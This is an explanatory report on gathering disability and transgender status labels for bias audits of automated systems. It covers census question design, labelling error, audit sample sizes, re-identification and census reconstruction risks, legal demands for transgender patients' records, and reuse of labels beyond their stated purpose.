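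The U.S. Census Bureau received more than 12,000 comments on proposed changes to the American Community Survey, most of which raised concerns about the disability questions, according to its *Next Steps on the American Community Survey Disability Questions* (2024). People feared that a lower count of disabled people would reduce funding for services and that new figures would not be comparable with old ones. The National Council on Disability (2023), a federal agency, objected to both the content of the change and how the Bureau handled it.

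In February 2024 the Bureau decided to keep the current questions for 2025, but it did not concede that the new ones were flawed. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Comments on the American Community Survey Disability Questions* quotes a later statement from the Bureau defending its test. Officials and advocates met that September to discuss next steps. The National Disability Rights Network's *Make It Count* (2026) shows that advocates still consider the official count too low.

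The cutoff caused much of the trouble. Graded answers would have let officials publish several figures from the same data, as some commenters requested, whereas yes-or-no answers permanently lose that detail. But the Bureau planned to use the narrow definition for its main figure, the one most people would have seen.

The cutoff can also change the result of an audit. Suppose a system fails 30% of people who have a lot of difficulty with some activity and 20% of everyone else. An auditor who uses the narrow definition finds a gap of 10 percentage points. With the broad definition, only about a quarter of the group (8.1 out of 31.7) experience the higher failure rate, so the gap shrinks to 2.6 points. But if the system also fails people with some difficulty at a higher rate, the narrow definition makes the gap look smaller by putting them in the comparison group.

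Even the current questions miss many people. Access Press' *Changes in collecting disability info* (2024) reports criticism that the questions do not fully capture mental health conditions, developmental disabilities or chronic conditions such as long COVID. None of the six covers speech, so a person whose only impairment is a stammer could truthfully answer "no" to all of them. The Washington Group's question on communication might have identified that person.

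A broader set of questions produces a much higher figure. *Comment on the Census Bureaus Proposal* (2023), a submission opposing the change, contrasts the ACS estimate of about 15% of adults with the 22.6% that the Survey of Income and Program Participation found for 2010. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About Disability* explains that the latter survey covers more activities, while the ACS can produce figures for individual counties.

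Legal definitions of disability also differ, so the law does not supply a single correct figure. *To Reduce Disability Bias in Technology, Start With Disability Data* (Aboulafia, Bogen and Swenor, 2024) compares two American definitions. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers people who have an impairment that affects a major life activity, have a history of one, or are perceived by others as having one. The Social Security Administration requires a condition that prevents substantial work and is expected to last at least a year or end in death. An employee with epilepsy could easily meet the first definition but not the second. An auditor of hiring software should therefore not use labels from a benefits database, even if every entry is correct.

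The dispute has since spread to another survey. In October 2026, ABC News' *Americans with disabilities worry about proposed changes to major national health survey* reported a plan to cut the adult health questions in the National Health Interview Survey from 490 to between 200 and 225. Advocates and researchers warn that the shorter version could count up to a quarter of wheelchair users and more than a third of blind or deaf people as not disabled. Officials expect the final cuts to be milder than earlier proposals.

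### Asking about gender in one step or two

A survey can ask people directly whether they are transgender, or it can use the two-step question, which asks for the sex recorded at birth and then the person's current gender. Anyone whose answers differ counts as transgender, whatever word they use for themselves. This includes people who transitioned long ago and now think of themselves simply as women or men, but it requires them to disclose the fact that would out them.

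Canada asked about sex and gender separately in its 2021 census, and 0.33% of people gave different answers to the two questions. The 2021 census in England and Wales asked one voluntary question, "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" People who answered "no" could write in their gender identity. The Office for National Statistics (2025), which ran the census, reports that 0.54% of people aged 16 and over answered "no" and 6.00% did not answer.

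The pattern of answers soon raised doubts. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of statistics on gender identity* found that people whose main language was not English (or Welsh, in Wales) made up 10% of the population but 29% of those recorded as transgender. Scotland had asked in 2022, "Do you consider yourself to be trans, or have a trans history?" Its form also defined the word "trans" and gave examples. The published counts make it possible to compare the two results:

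| Share recorded as transgender | England and Wales, 2021 | Scotland, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 16 and over | 0.54% | 0.44% |
| Main language English (or Welsh, in Wales) | 0.42% | 0.43% |
| Speaks English not well or not at all | 2.2% | 0.47% |

The censuses of England and Wales and of Scotland give very similar estimates of the transgender share of people whose main language is English, but their estimates for people who speak little or no English differ by a factor of almost five. There is no obvious reason why people in this second group should be transgender so much more often in England and Wales than in Scotland, so misunderstanding of the question is the best explanation.

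The Office for National Statistics later sorted the "no" answers by how far it could trust them. Of the people who gave them, 32% clearly indicated that they were transgender, for example by writing "non-binary". A further 45% wrote nothing usable, and 23% wrote a gender that matched the sex they gave elsewhere on the form. Some of these doubtful answers must be genuine. A trans man, for instance, might have answered "male" to the question about sex and then written "man". But when statisticians linked part of the census to birth records, they confirmed that the census had wrongly recorded some people as transgender, though they could not estimate how many.

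If all the doubtful answers were mistakes, the transgender share would fall from 0.54% to 0.17%. Fewer than four people in every thousand would need to have misunderstood the question to cause that drop. The Office for Statistics Regulation explains that wrong answers have a larger effect when the group is small, and that the census designers had concentrated on recording transgender people correctly. The greater danger was that other people would be counted as transgender by mistake.

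The Office for National Statistics initially defended the wording. It had made the questionnaire available in nearly 50 languages and rehearsed the census with more than 100,000 households. In its trials, people understood a direct question about being transgender less well. Scotland's results weaken that defence, although the definition and examples on the Scottish form may have helped more than the direct wording did.

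The University of Oxford's *Flawed census question leads to inaccurate data on gender identity* reports the sociologist Michael Biggs's argument that the results for England and Wales are implausible when broken down by geography, language, education, ethnicity and religion. His *Counting transgender people in Britain* adds that they conflict with referrals to gender clinics and signatures on a pro-transgender petition. The evidence on language is hard to rebut, but the comparisons with referrals and signatures are weaker because many transgender people never attend a clinic or sign a petition.

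In September 2024 the Office for Statistics Regulation cancelled the figures' accreditation at the statisticians' request. The figures are now "official statistics in development". The overall estimate of about one person in 200 still roughly agrees with other sources, but the statisticians warn against using the figures for smaller categories, such as trans men or non-binary people.

Even the examples on a form can change those categories. Scotland listed "non-binary" as a possible answer, and 0.20% of people chose it. England and Wales offered only an empty box, and 0.06% wrote it in. Of the people recorded as transgender, 45% in England and Wales gave no specific identity, compared with 16% in Scotland.

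Other countries are still deciding what to ask. *Australia adds optional gender identity and sexual orientation questions to census* (Mcguirk, 2026) reports that Australia included a gender identity question for the first time in August 2026, with the options man, woman, non-binary, another term, and "prefer not to answer". *New US Census Rules May Require Trans Americans to Disclose Birth Sex* (Davis, 2026) reports a proposal to require questions about biological sex in the 2030 US census. A birth-sex question is only half of the two-step method, so on its own it would make transgender people reveal a sensitive fact without allowing statisticians to count them.

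### Labels based on appearance

A census can ask people who they are, but researchers cannot ask everyone pictured in a collection of hundreds of millions of photographs from the web. They turn instead to ascription and to software that imitates it. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in one such collection, which developers have used to train image-generating models. They wanted to find out how much of the models' bias comes from the pictures.

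The researchers first had three AI models sort a sample of pictures into "female", "male", "mixed" (people of different genders) and "unclear". They used the pictures on which the models agreed to train a classifier, which then labelled almost 200 million images of people. On the test portion of the researchers' own data, the classifier matched the label the three models had agreed on 97.2% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often the classifier matched people's own descriptions of themselves, because nobody knew what those were.

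When two human annotators checked 648 images, they never chose "male" where the classifier had chosen "female", or the reverse. But they found that the classifier sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when most of the person was hidden. The classifier had learned to predict what an observer would assume, and agreement between observers can't show whether that assumption is correct.

Using the labels, the researchers could predict 60 to 70% of the gender bias in two kinds of model from how often men and women appeared alongside particular words in the training data. Perceived gender is a reasonable measure for this purpose because the models learn from appearances. But the labels can't be used to compare transgender people with others, because the classifier labels a trans woman "female" or "male" based on how she looks in her picture.

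Girrbach and colleagues did not include a non-binary category in their classifier. They explain that fewer than 1% of the perceived gender labels in FACET, an image collection labelled by people, are "nonbinary", and that an AI model they had tested earlier rarely used the word. These low counts are weak evidence of how many non-binary people appear in the pictures, since non-binary people have no particular look. A lack of labels also makes it harder to train software to use the category, so the next dataset is likely to omit it too. The researchers accept that their choice contributes to the erasure of non-binary people.

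### The person behind a wrong label

One wrong label makes no visible difference in a total of 200 million, but being labelled a man is itself an injury to a trans woman. Girrbach and colleagues call misgendering a direct harm to people whose identity differs from their perceived gender. They tried to limit this harm by analysing whole groups, restricting access to the labels and warning against their use for surveillance or profiling.

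Other wrong labels cause different harms. If an employer's records show a disabled worker as not disabled, managers may dismiss a request for adjustments as unfounded. Someone recorded as transgender after misreading a form may face the hostility that transgender people face, without knowing why. An organisation that keeps individuals' labels should therefore let people see and correct them, even when the mistakes are too few to affect an audit.

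### How a few mistakes can hide a gap

When a group is small, wrongly labeling even a small fraction of other users as members can make the labels unreliable. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, of whom 500 (0.5%) belong to the group. If the labels correctly identify 90% of members and mistakenly include 0.3% of everyone else, they cover 450 members and about 299 non-members. Only about 60% of the people with the label belong to the group.

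Let *p* be the prevalence, *s* the share of members who receive the label and *f* the share of other people who receive it by mistake. The share of correct labels, *q*, is then

$$q = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f} = \frac{0.005 \times 0.9}{0.005 \times 0.9 + 0.995 \times 0.003} \approx 0.60$$

Suppose the system fails 20% of members and 10% of other people, a true gap of 10 points. The labelled group is 60% members and 40% non-members, so its failure rate is about 16%. The unlabelled group contains so few members that its failure rate is almost exactly 10%. The auditor therefore measures a gap of about 6 points.

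In a group that makes up 20% of users, the same labelling error rates would reduce the measured gap only to 9.6 points. The gap shrinks more for small groups because people outside the group, who might be labelled by mistake, outnumber members by more. For the same reason, identifying all 500 members in the first example would raise the measured gap only to about 6.3 points, while reducing the rate of mistaken labels among other people from 0.3% to 0.03% would raise it to 9.4.

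An auditor who knew the error rates could correct the result by dividing the measured gap by 0.6. An organisation knows these rates if it adds random errors to labels on purpose to protect privacy. For ordinary mistakes, somebody has to find the rates by checking the labels against a more reliable source. The British statisticians had birth records for part of the population but still could not work out how often people had misunderstood the question.

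The calculation also assumes that the system works as well for mislabelled people as for everyone else. This may not hold, because the people most likely to misunderstand the census question spoke little English. Suppose that a speech recogniser fails 10% of people, transgender or not, but 25% of those mislabelled as transgender, because it recognises their accents poorly. The labelled group would again have a failure rate of about 16%, and the auditor would report the same 6-point gap, even though the system worked no worse for transgender users than for other people. Collecting more transgender voices would not address the cause of that gap, which is poor recognition of accents.

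### How many labelled people an audit needs

Even perfect labels are of little use if there are too few of them. Suppose a system fails 20% of its users overall, a rate the auditor knows precisely because there are so many users, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a failure rate of 25% in one group.

Two conventions determine how many members the test needs. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. These choices put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the usual approximation:

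$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25 \times (1 - 0.25)}{(0.25 - 0.20)^2} \approx 588$$

So the audit needs about 588 labelled members. If 1% of users belong to the group and 30% of them answer the question, the service needs about 588 ÷ (0.01 × 0.3) = 196,000 users. For a group as small as the transgender population, at about 0.5%, it needs 392,000 at the same response rate. A large platform can have that many users, but few employers or hospitals can.

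The number of people needed depends most on the size of the gap. To detect a rise from 20% to 22.5%, half the previous gap, the auditor would need about 2,190 members. A handful of speakers can be enough to reveal a failure as severe as that of commercial speech services with severe dysarthria. Labelling mistakes also increase the number needed. If labels were as unreliable as in the earlier example, the labelled group's failure rate would be about 23% instead of 25%, and the auditor would need about 1,540 labelled people.

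Speech research offers a real case of a group with too few people in the data. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of speech models on Common Voice, a collection of recordings whose speakers could give their gender as "male", "female" or "other". Some models worked best for men and others for women, but none worked best for speakers labelled "other".

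That consistency is suggestive, but each language had only between 8 and 86 such speakers. If each speaker counted as one success or failure, 86 would be enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 20% to about 34%, but smaller gaps would often go unnoticed. With eight speakers, one person's bad result would move the group's failure rate by 12.5 percentage points. More recordings from the same eight people would not solve this, because they would mostly measure those eight voices more precisely. The researchers called the test preliminary.

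"Other" is also a poor label for transgender people, since many would choose "female" or "male". Sheppard and colleagues add that a gender label that seems harmless for most speakers can out the few who choose a different one.

### When the people who answer are different

The figure of 196,000 users holds only if the 30% who answer resemble the 70% who don't. If they differ, a larger sample won't correct the error and will only make the auditor more confident in the wrong result. For example, a system might fail 20% of the group's members who answer, 30% of those who don't, and 20% of everyone outside the group. The true rate for the group is 27%, but the auditor measures 20% and reports no gap.

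There are good reasons to expect such differences. The National Disability Rights Network lists inaccessible survey formats among the barriers to counting disabled people. Someone whose screen reader can't handle a company's form may be unable to report a disability on it, and the company's other software may well fail the same person. The audit would lack labels for the people it was meant to find. Fear of discrimination can have a similar effect if people who have already been treated badly are the least willing to answer.

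An auditor who knows nothing about the people who don't answer can still calculate the range of possible failure rates. If 30% of a group answer and the system fails 25% of them, the rate for the whole group could be anything from 7.5%, if it fails none of the others, to 77.5%, if it fails all of them. If 70% answered, the minimum that the British benefits department required before analysing a characteristic, the range would still run from 17.5% to 47.5%. Such a threshold rules out the worst cases but can't guarantee a reliable ratio.

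The true rate is unlikely to lie at either extreme, and auditors often narrow the range by giving more weight to under-represented people, such as older members of the group. Weighting by age doesn't correct for people missing because they were afraid to disclose, unless that fear is related to age. It also requires reliable figures on the makeup of the whole group, which are hard to get for transgender people, even from the census.

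In England and Wales, about 2.9 million people skipped the census question on gender identity, eleven times as many as the census recorded as transgender. If one in 50 of them were transgender, the recorded total would rise by 22%. The Office for National Statistics therefore would not say whether its estimate was too high or too low, even after finding evidence of mistaken "no" answers. Skipping the question also doesn't reliably show that someone is hiding a transgender identity, since people who spoke English poorly were about twice as likely to skip it as those who spoke it as their main language.

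### One label for many disabilities

Combining all disabilities into one group is one way to get enough labelled people, but it can obscure a gap that affects people with a particular disability. Suppose automated interview software wrongly rejects 40% of applicants with serious hearing difficulty and 20% of applicants without a disability. People with hearing difficulty make up about 29% of disabled people under the current ACS questions. If the software wrongly rejected 20% of other disabled applicants, the combined rate for disabled applicants would be about 26%, and the 20-point gap would appear to be only 6 points.

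The gap could even disappear. For example, if remote interviews suit applicants who find travel difficult, the software might wrongly reject only 12% of disabled applicants without hearing difficulty. The combined rate for disabled applicants would then be 20%, the same as for applicants without a disability. An auditor comparing these two rates would not detect the problem, even with a million accurate "disabled" labels.

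Testing each disability separately increases the risk of false alarms. With six tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is about 26% if the tests are independent. A standard correction raises the number of people needed in each group from about 590 to about 910. People can also have several disabilities at once, so six yes-or-no questions produce 63 combinations with at least one "yes". Trewin concludes that testing every subgroup is impractical and that there will rarely be enough data or detail to do it.

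Auditors can run fewer tests if they first consider how the system works. Trewin advises developers to ask who would produce unusual data and which disability groups a failure could affect most severely. Auditors can begin with the likely failures that Guo and colleagues list. For a speech recogniser, asking how people speak makes more sense than asking whether they are disabled.

More specific labels also apply to fewer people. If 170 in 100,000 people have dysarthria and 30% of users answer the question, a company would need about 1.15 million users to find 590 with the condition. To measure gaps of moderate size, recruiting volunteers, as the speech projects did, is far more practical.

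## How can a stored label expose the person who gave it?

Members of a group too small for a reliable audit are also easy to pick out. A hacker can steal an organisation's file, including the labels. Even if the file stays secure, the organisation can expose people by publishing statistics computed from the labels or releasing a model trained on them. A prosecutor can also demand the file with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence.

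### Why small groups are easier to single out

A record with the name removed can still be re-identified, or matched to the person it describes, if the remaining details fit only one person. Scientific American's *How Census Data Put Trans Children at Risk* cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who showed that a ZIP code, date of birth and sex are enough to re-identify almost 90% of US citizens. Adding a rare label makes re-identification easier because fewer people share it.

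Suppose an employer with 100 staff publishes survey results by group. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, and its members are spread randomly across workplaces, the chance that a given member is the only one among *n* staff is

$$(1-p)^{\,n-1}$$

The chance is 61% for a transgender employee, with *p* at 0.5%, and 84% for someone with dysarthria. It is less than one in a million for someone who counts as disabled under the current American Community Survey questions, although a more specific label would remove that protection.

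When only one person has the label, the group's average is that person's answer. Employers can withhold figures for very small groups, but readers may be able to recover them by subtraction. If one table shows that 31 of 100 staff reported harassment, and another shows that 30 of the 99 who aren't transgender did, any reader can work out that the one transgender employee reported it too.

### Rebuilding records from published tables

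Census tables allow the same arithmetic on a much larger scale. Officials long treated tables of counts as safer than individual records. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, reports that when the US Census Bureau first released individual records on magnetic tape in 1962, it included one person in 1,000 and left out names and some details of where people lived. By 2010 the Bureau released individual records only for areas with at least 100,000 people, but it published tables for single census blocks, some of which have one resident.

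*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn those tables back into records. The attacker treats each block as an unknown list of people, each with a sex, an age band, a race and an ethnicity. Each published count, such as "four residents under five" or "one Asian woman", becomes an equation the list must satisfy. Software searches for lists that satisfy all the equations. If only one list fits, it must match the file the Bureau used to compile the tables.

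The researchers, many of them current or former Census Bureau staff, rebuilt individual records from 34 of the 180 sets of tables from the 2010 census. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list of residents' records fitted the tables, and an attacker could establish this from the published tables alone. The rebuilt records contain no names. To add them, an attacker would match the records by block, age and sex to a commercial database of names and addresses.

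### Linking two censuses to find transgender children

Comparing two rebuilt censuses taken ten years apart can show who reported a different sex in the second and may therefore be transgender. *The Risk of Linked Census Data to Transgender Youth* (Flaxman and Keyes, 2025) estimates how many children in Texas such a comparison could expose. The state's governor had directed child protection officials to investigate the parents of transgender children who received gender-affirming care (medical treatment that supports a gender transition).

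The real records are confidential, so the researchers built an artificial population. Flaxman (2022), in *The risk of linked census data to transgender children*, sets out the steps:

1. Create a population with the same households and structure as the 2010 census.
2. Give each person a gender, using rates from a federal health survey.
3. Keep only children aged seven or younger, who would still be under 18 in 2020.
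4. Age the children by ten years and move most of them to new homes, leaving 23% at the same address.
5. Decide which sex each household would report in 2020, based on the child's gender.

The final version of the study had 3,095,857 young children and assumed that 0.2% of them were transgender and would have a different sex reported in 2020. A child who had moved was hard to trace, so the number at risk was

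$$3{,}095{,}857 \times 0.002 \times 0.23 \approx 1{,}424$$

The simulated attacker looks for a child whose combination of age, race and ethnicity is unique in a block in 2010. The attacker then looks in the same block in 2020 for one person who is ten years older and has the same race and ethnicity. If the sex differs, the attacker flags the child as transgender. Flaxman's slides include small invented examples:

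| Block | 2010 tables | 2020 tables | Attacker's guess | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2315 | One Black boy aged 5 | One Black girl aged 15 | Transgender | Transgender |
| 3502 | One Black boy aged 4 | One Black girl aged 14 | Transgender | A different child |
| 4901 | Two Latino children aged 7, a boy and a girl | Two Latino teenagers aged 17, a boy and a girl | None | Neither is transgender |

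Flaxman and Keyes then measured how well the Bureau's protections worked:

| Protection | Transgender young people identified | Share of the 1,424 at risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 657 | 46% |
| Record swapping in both censuses | 605 | 42% |
| Swapping in 2010, TopDown in 2020 | 194 | 14% |

Record swapping, the Bureau's older method, exchanges the locations of some households before statisticians compile the tables. The simulation swapped 5% of households in each census, so about 90% (0.95 × 0.95) kept their true location both times. This explains why swapping reduced the number of identifications by only 8%.

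TopDown, the newer method, adds random errors to the counts and then adjusts them so the totals for small areas agree with those for larger ones. It uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on one person's data. With these changes, a block's only 15-year-old Black girl might be missing from the tables or appear as a boy. With TopDown, 68% fewer young people were identified than with swapping in both censuses.

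Flaxman and Keyes conclude that the settings the Bureau used in 2020 give the maximum protection achievable against this attack. Even that protection can't prevent every identification, because the 2010 tables are already public and the Bureau could add error only to the 2020 tables. However much error it adds, some blocks where a transgender child lives will show a changed sex by chance. Beyond a certain point, more error makes the tables less useful without reducing the number of children found.

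Most of the attacker's guesses are wrong. National Academies' *Privacy Concerns* (2023), the record of a workshop where Flaxman presented an earlier version of the study, reports that under record swapping the attacker correctly flagged 605 transgender children and wrongly flagged 77,426 others. That means 0.78% of the flags were correct, compared with 0.47% under a test version of TopDown.

An official with only this list could not confidently say that a particular child was transgender. But under swapping, a flagged child was still about four times as likely to be transgender as the average child, and under the test version, more than twice as likely. Someone who also had school gossip or pharmacy data could use the list to decide which children to look into first. An agency willing to act on weak suspicion could investigate tens of thousands of families with no transgender child.

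The simulation probably understates how hard the attack would be, because it assumes that households report a child's race and ethnicity identically in both censuses and that block boundaries stay the same. Flaxman suggested that the Bureau test the results against its confidential records.

He also calculated that releasing the records with names attached would expose about 6,200 children, over 30 times as many as the attack on the TopDown tables, because an attacker could follow the children who moved. Even then, 62% of the transgender children in the simulation would stay hidden because their households reported the same sex in both censuses.

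### How serious are reconstruction attacks?

The Census Bureau first reported that an attacker with accurate outside data could re-identify as many as 179 million people from the 2010 census tables, about 58% of the population. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argues that this figure is based on only one of a practically infinite number of possible reconstructions.

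The argument turns on age. The block tables that Muralidhar used put adults into bands such as 25 to 29. Exact ages appear only in tables for tracts, which are larger areas made up of many blocks. One tract in Laramie County, Wyoming, had 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29, spread over nine blocks. The tract table shows that one was 25, seven were 26, two were 27, two were 28 and one was 29. The number of ways to assign those ages to the men is

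$$\frac{13!}{1!\,7!\,2!\,2!\,1!} = 308{,}880$$

Every one of these assignments fits the tables. Muralidhar made ten reconstructions for all 338 men in that age band in the tract and matched each to a hypothetical file of names. Each attempt appeared to identify between 76% and 81% of the records, but on average, any two attempts gave the same name to the same record only 16% of the time. No record received the same name in nine or more of the ten attempts.

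Abowd and his co-authors reply that such critics formulate the problem incompletely. Their figure of 97 million counts only people in blocks where a single reconstruction is possible, so no alternative can contradict it. They also group ages into 38 bands, which do not distinguish a man of 26 from a man of 28. Muralidhar's result and theirs can therefore both be correct. His objection weakens the claim about 179 million people more than the claim about 97 million.

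It is also less reassuring for children than for adults, because the Bureau's 38 age bands include a separate one for each year below 20. The ambiguity that Muralidhar found among men in their late twenties does not arise in the same way for a five-year-old.

Another objection is that a good guess about someone is not a leak. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* reports that the Census Bureau's attack inferred people's race and ethnicity with 75% precision on average, and that an attack using tables protected by TopDown can do substantially better. In a block where nearly everyone is white, an outsider can guess that a resident is white without any attack.

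Guessing from the neighbours explains much of the attack's success with typical residents, but not with unusual ones. Abowd and colleagues separately examined 3.4 million people who differed in race or ethnicity from the most common type of resident in their block and whose other details made them unique there. A guess based on the neighbours would be wrong for all of them, but the attack was right 95% of the time.

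Attackers may still struggle to tell which unusual records to trust in blocks with more than one solution. One proposed method is to run the reconstruction many times and rank records by how often they reappear. *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) found that the top-ranked records are the most common ones, which reveal little about any individual, while rare records go unnoticed. This makes the method less useful for finding transgender people.

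An auditor who publishes only a few tables can still expose individuals. In *Research highlights*, the privacy consultant Ted describes an attack designed for such small releases. The attacker lists possible statements, such as "exactly one person aged 70 lives in this block", and uses software to check which of them hold in every dataset that fits the tables. The attacker can then be certain of some facts about individuals even though most of the dataset remains unknown. A company that publishes error rates by disability, site and job grade should therefore check the tables together, since each may look harmless alone.

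### How a trained model reveals whose data it learned from

Speech projects reduce errors for disabled people by training recognisers on their recordings. The finished model may reveal who took part, even though it contains no list of speakers. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. If everyone in the training data had dysarthria, correctly confirming that a person's recording was used reveals that they have the condition.

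The attack works because models often behave differently on examples they were trained on, usually by giving more confident answers. The attacker trains substitute models, some with a given record and some without it, to measure the difference, and then checks which group the real model's confidence on that record fits better.

Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, measured this risk separately for each subgroup. Their score averages two success rates:

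$$\text{risk} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{members recognised}}{\text{all members}} + \frac{\text{non-members recognised}}{\text{all non-members}}\right)$$

Here "members" are people in the training data, and a score of 50% is no better than guessing. The researchers tested three attacks and five methods for making models fairer on one artificial dataset and six standard ones, covering subjects such as bank marketing, credit and reoffending. They split each dataset by age, race or sex and by whether the person's outcome was favourable.

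The smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed, whichever attack or fairness method the researchers used. In their mathematical explanation, one record's influence on what a model learns about a group is roughly proportional to $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the number of people from that group in the training data. Removing one of 50 people takes away 2% of the group's data, which is easier to detect than the 0.02% lost by removing one of 5,000. The derivation assumes that the model learns about each group more or less separately, but the experiments support its main prediction.

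Making a model fairer did not always increase the risk that it would leak information. Reweighing, which gives more weight to under-represented people during training, often reduced the risk slightly. Another method reduced it strongly for one type of model but did badly for others. None of the methods removed the disadvantage of belonging to a small group. The methods changed overall accuracy by no more than 1 to 3%, but changed accuracy for some subgroups by as much as 33%.

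Training with differential privacy usually brought the risk close to 50%, but accuracy fell below 5% for several subgroups. Gaps between groups sometimes narrowed because the model had become worse for everyone, which a reader of a disaggregated evaluation could have mistaken for progress. At weaker privacy settings on the reoffending data, one under-represented subgroup lost much of its privacy protection while accuracy for that subgroup fell by up to 49%.

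The study did not test labels for disability or transgender status. Transgender people may well face a higher risk than the groups it examined, since they are a far smaller share of the population than any of them, but only an experiment with such data could show how much higher. The danger also depends on the dataset, because learning that someone's record came from a gender clinic outs them, while learning that it came from a bank's customer data reveals little.

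### Demands for medical records

A hospital's file has patients' names, addresses and diagnoses, so anyone who obtains it doesn't have to guess at them with a statistical attack. The US Justice Department has demanded such files from providers of gender-affirming care to minors, and courts have disagreed about whether it may have them.

Federal prosecutors in Texas used a criminal grand jury investigation to seek transgender patients' records from New York hospitals. A federal judge temporarily blocked them in June 2026. According to Associated Press' *Judge temporarily blocks subpoenas in criminal probe of transgender care* (2026), the judge called the demand part of an effort to "demonize and eradicate an entire population of transgender" people. Law360's *NY Judge Halts DOJ Bid For Trans Youth Medical Records* reports that, for the subpoena to the hospital group NYU Langone, the judge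 found that the investigation did not outweigh the patients' interest in privacy.

The Justice Department appealed against a July injunction and asked for access to the records in the meantime. An appeals court refused in August, as The Advocate's *Trans kids’ medical records remain private after Trump DOJ loses again* (2026) reports. The legal journalist Geidner (2026) notes that two of the three judges were Trump appointees and that none recorded a dissent. The ruling protects the records while the case continues but doesn't settle the appeal.

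California patients won a similar order in July. It protected patients of Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford from another grand jury demand, according to The Advocate's *Federal judge blocks DOJ from getting its hands on trans children’s private* (2026).

The department did better against QueerDoc, a telehealth clinic based in Washington state. A district judge had thrown out the department's subpoena, but an appeals court reinstated it on August 14, 2026 (Scarcella, *US appeals court revives Justice Department subpoena to gender-affirming care provider*, 2026). The court held that President Trump's goal of ending gender-affirming care is not improper and can't justify quashing the subpoena, according to ABC News' *Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena* (2026).

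Ryan (2026), in a post under Scarcella's headline, summarises how the judges disagreed. The subpoena covered 15 categories of records, from billing data to patients' files. The two judges in the majority wanted specific evidence of bad faith and would not infer it from policy statements. The dissenting judge saw "a mountain of evidence" that the department was using criminal investigations to pressure clinics into stopping treatment. The lower court still had to decide whether particular requests, including the one for patients' files, went too far.

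| Target | What the department sought | Position after the August 2026 rulings |
|---|---|---|
| New York hospitals | Records of transgender patients treated as minors | Blocked during the appeal |
| Stanford children's hospital | Patients' records | Blocked by the July order |
| QueerDoc | 15 categories of records, including patients' files | Subpoena reinstated, its breadth still undecided |

These rulings protect patients only while the hospital alone controls their files, because a court can't make a record secret again after an official has read it. In 2023 Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee told transgender patients that it had already given their records to the state's attorney general, who was investigating the hospital's billing.

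### Lists from records the government already holds

A state can identify people who changed their recorded sex without a hospital's help if its own records show the change. In 2022 the Texas attorney general's office asked the Department of Public Safety for data on people who had changed the sex on their driving licences. The department counted more than 16,000 changes over two years, though some may have corrected clerical errors. It said it couldn't produce an accurate list and had handed over no data.

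In 2024 the same department stopped accepting most such changes and told staff to forward the details of anyone who requested one to an internal email address. A transgender person could therefore end up on a list for requesting a change that the state refused.

Disabled people faced a similar prospect in April 2025, when the National Institutes of Health described plans to combine health records from many sources for autism research. Autistic people and their families feared a national registry, and the health department denied that it was creating one. In May the institutes announced a data platform that would start with claims from people diagnosed with autism and enrolled in Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. The agencies promised to follow privacy law. Officials needed no subpoena because a government agency already held the claims. The platform could help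 researchers study autistic people's health care, but a diagnosis recorded so that insurance would pay for treatment would also become a way to select people for a federal database.

The proposed rules for the 2030 census could create another record of this kind. In September 2026 the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed standards for which personal questions the form may include, arguing that questions about "immaterial personal characteristics" should not distort the count. Davis reports that the rules would ban questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the short form but allow one about biological sex. Critics say that transgender people could avoid disclosing their biological sex only by lying or refusing to take part. Public comments are due by November 2, according to Hands Off Our Census' *The proposal* (2026), and legal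 challenges are expected, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The Bureau has not collected any answers under the proposal.

If the rule takes effect, it could make linked censuses more revealing. Suppose a household reported a transgender woman as female in 2020, and she answers "male" in 2030 because the question is about biological sex. Her records would then show the kind of change the simulated attacker looked for, even though she had transitioned long before either census. Tables without race or ethnicity would give outsiders fewer details to identify her by, but someone with access to the confidential files wouldn't need those details, because the files can be linked by name.

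Federal law lets the Census Bureau use census answers only for statistics, but statistics can still help officials target a minority by showing which neighbourhoods its members live in. At the workshop recorded by the National Academies, the law professor Margaret Hu recalled that the Department of Homeland Security asked the Bureau for a special tabulation of Arab Americans after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Bureau could supply it from published data without revealing names or individual answers.

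## How does a label collected to detect bias end up serving other ends?

Most identity labels have looser rules than census answers do, and the organisation that holds them can put them to new uses without a hacker or prosecutor being involved. Privacy researchers call this function creep, the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. It seldom requires bad intent, because a team with a problem to solve will usually try whatever spare data it has.

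### Three uses of the same label

Suppose a bank asks its customers whether they are disabled so that it can test its loan model for bias. Write *A* for the answer and *x* for everything else the bank knows about the customer. The bank can now use *A* in three ways:

| Use of the label | What the bank does | What it means for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Test variable | Decides each loan from *x* alone, then compares the results for different values of *A* | No direct effect |
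| Input to a decision | Decides each loan from *x* and *A* together | The answer can win or lose them the loan |
| Target for a classifier | Trains a model to guess *A* from *x*, then runs it on people who left the question blank | People who never answered get a label anyway |

Customers agreed only to the bias test. But their answers are stored identically in all three cases, so nobody can tell from the database how the bank is using them.

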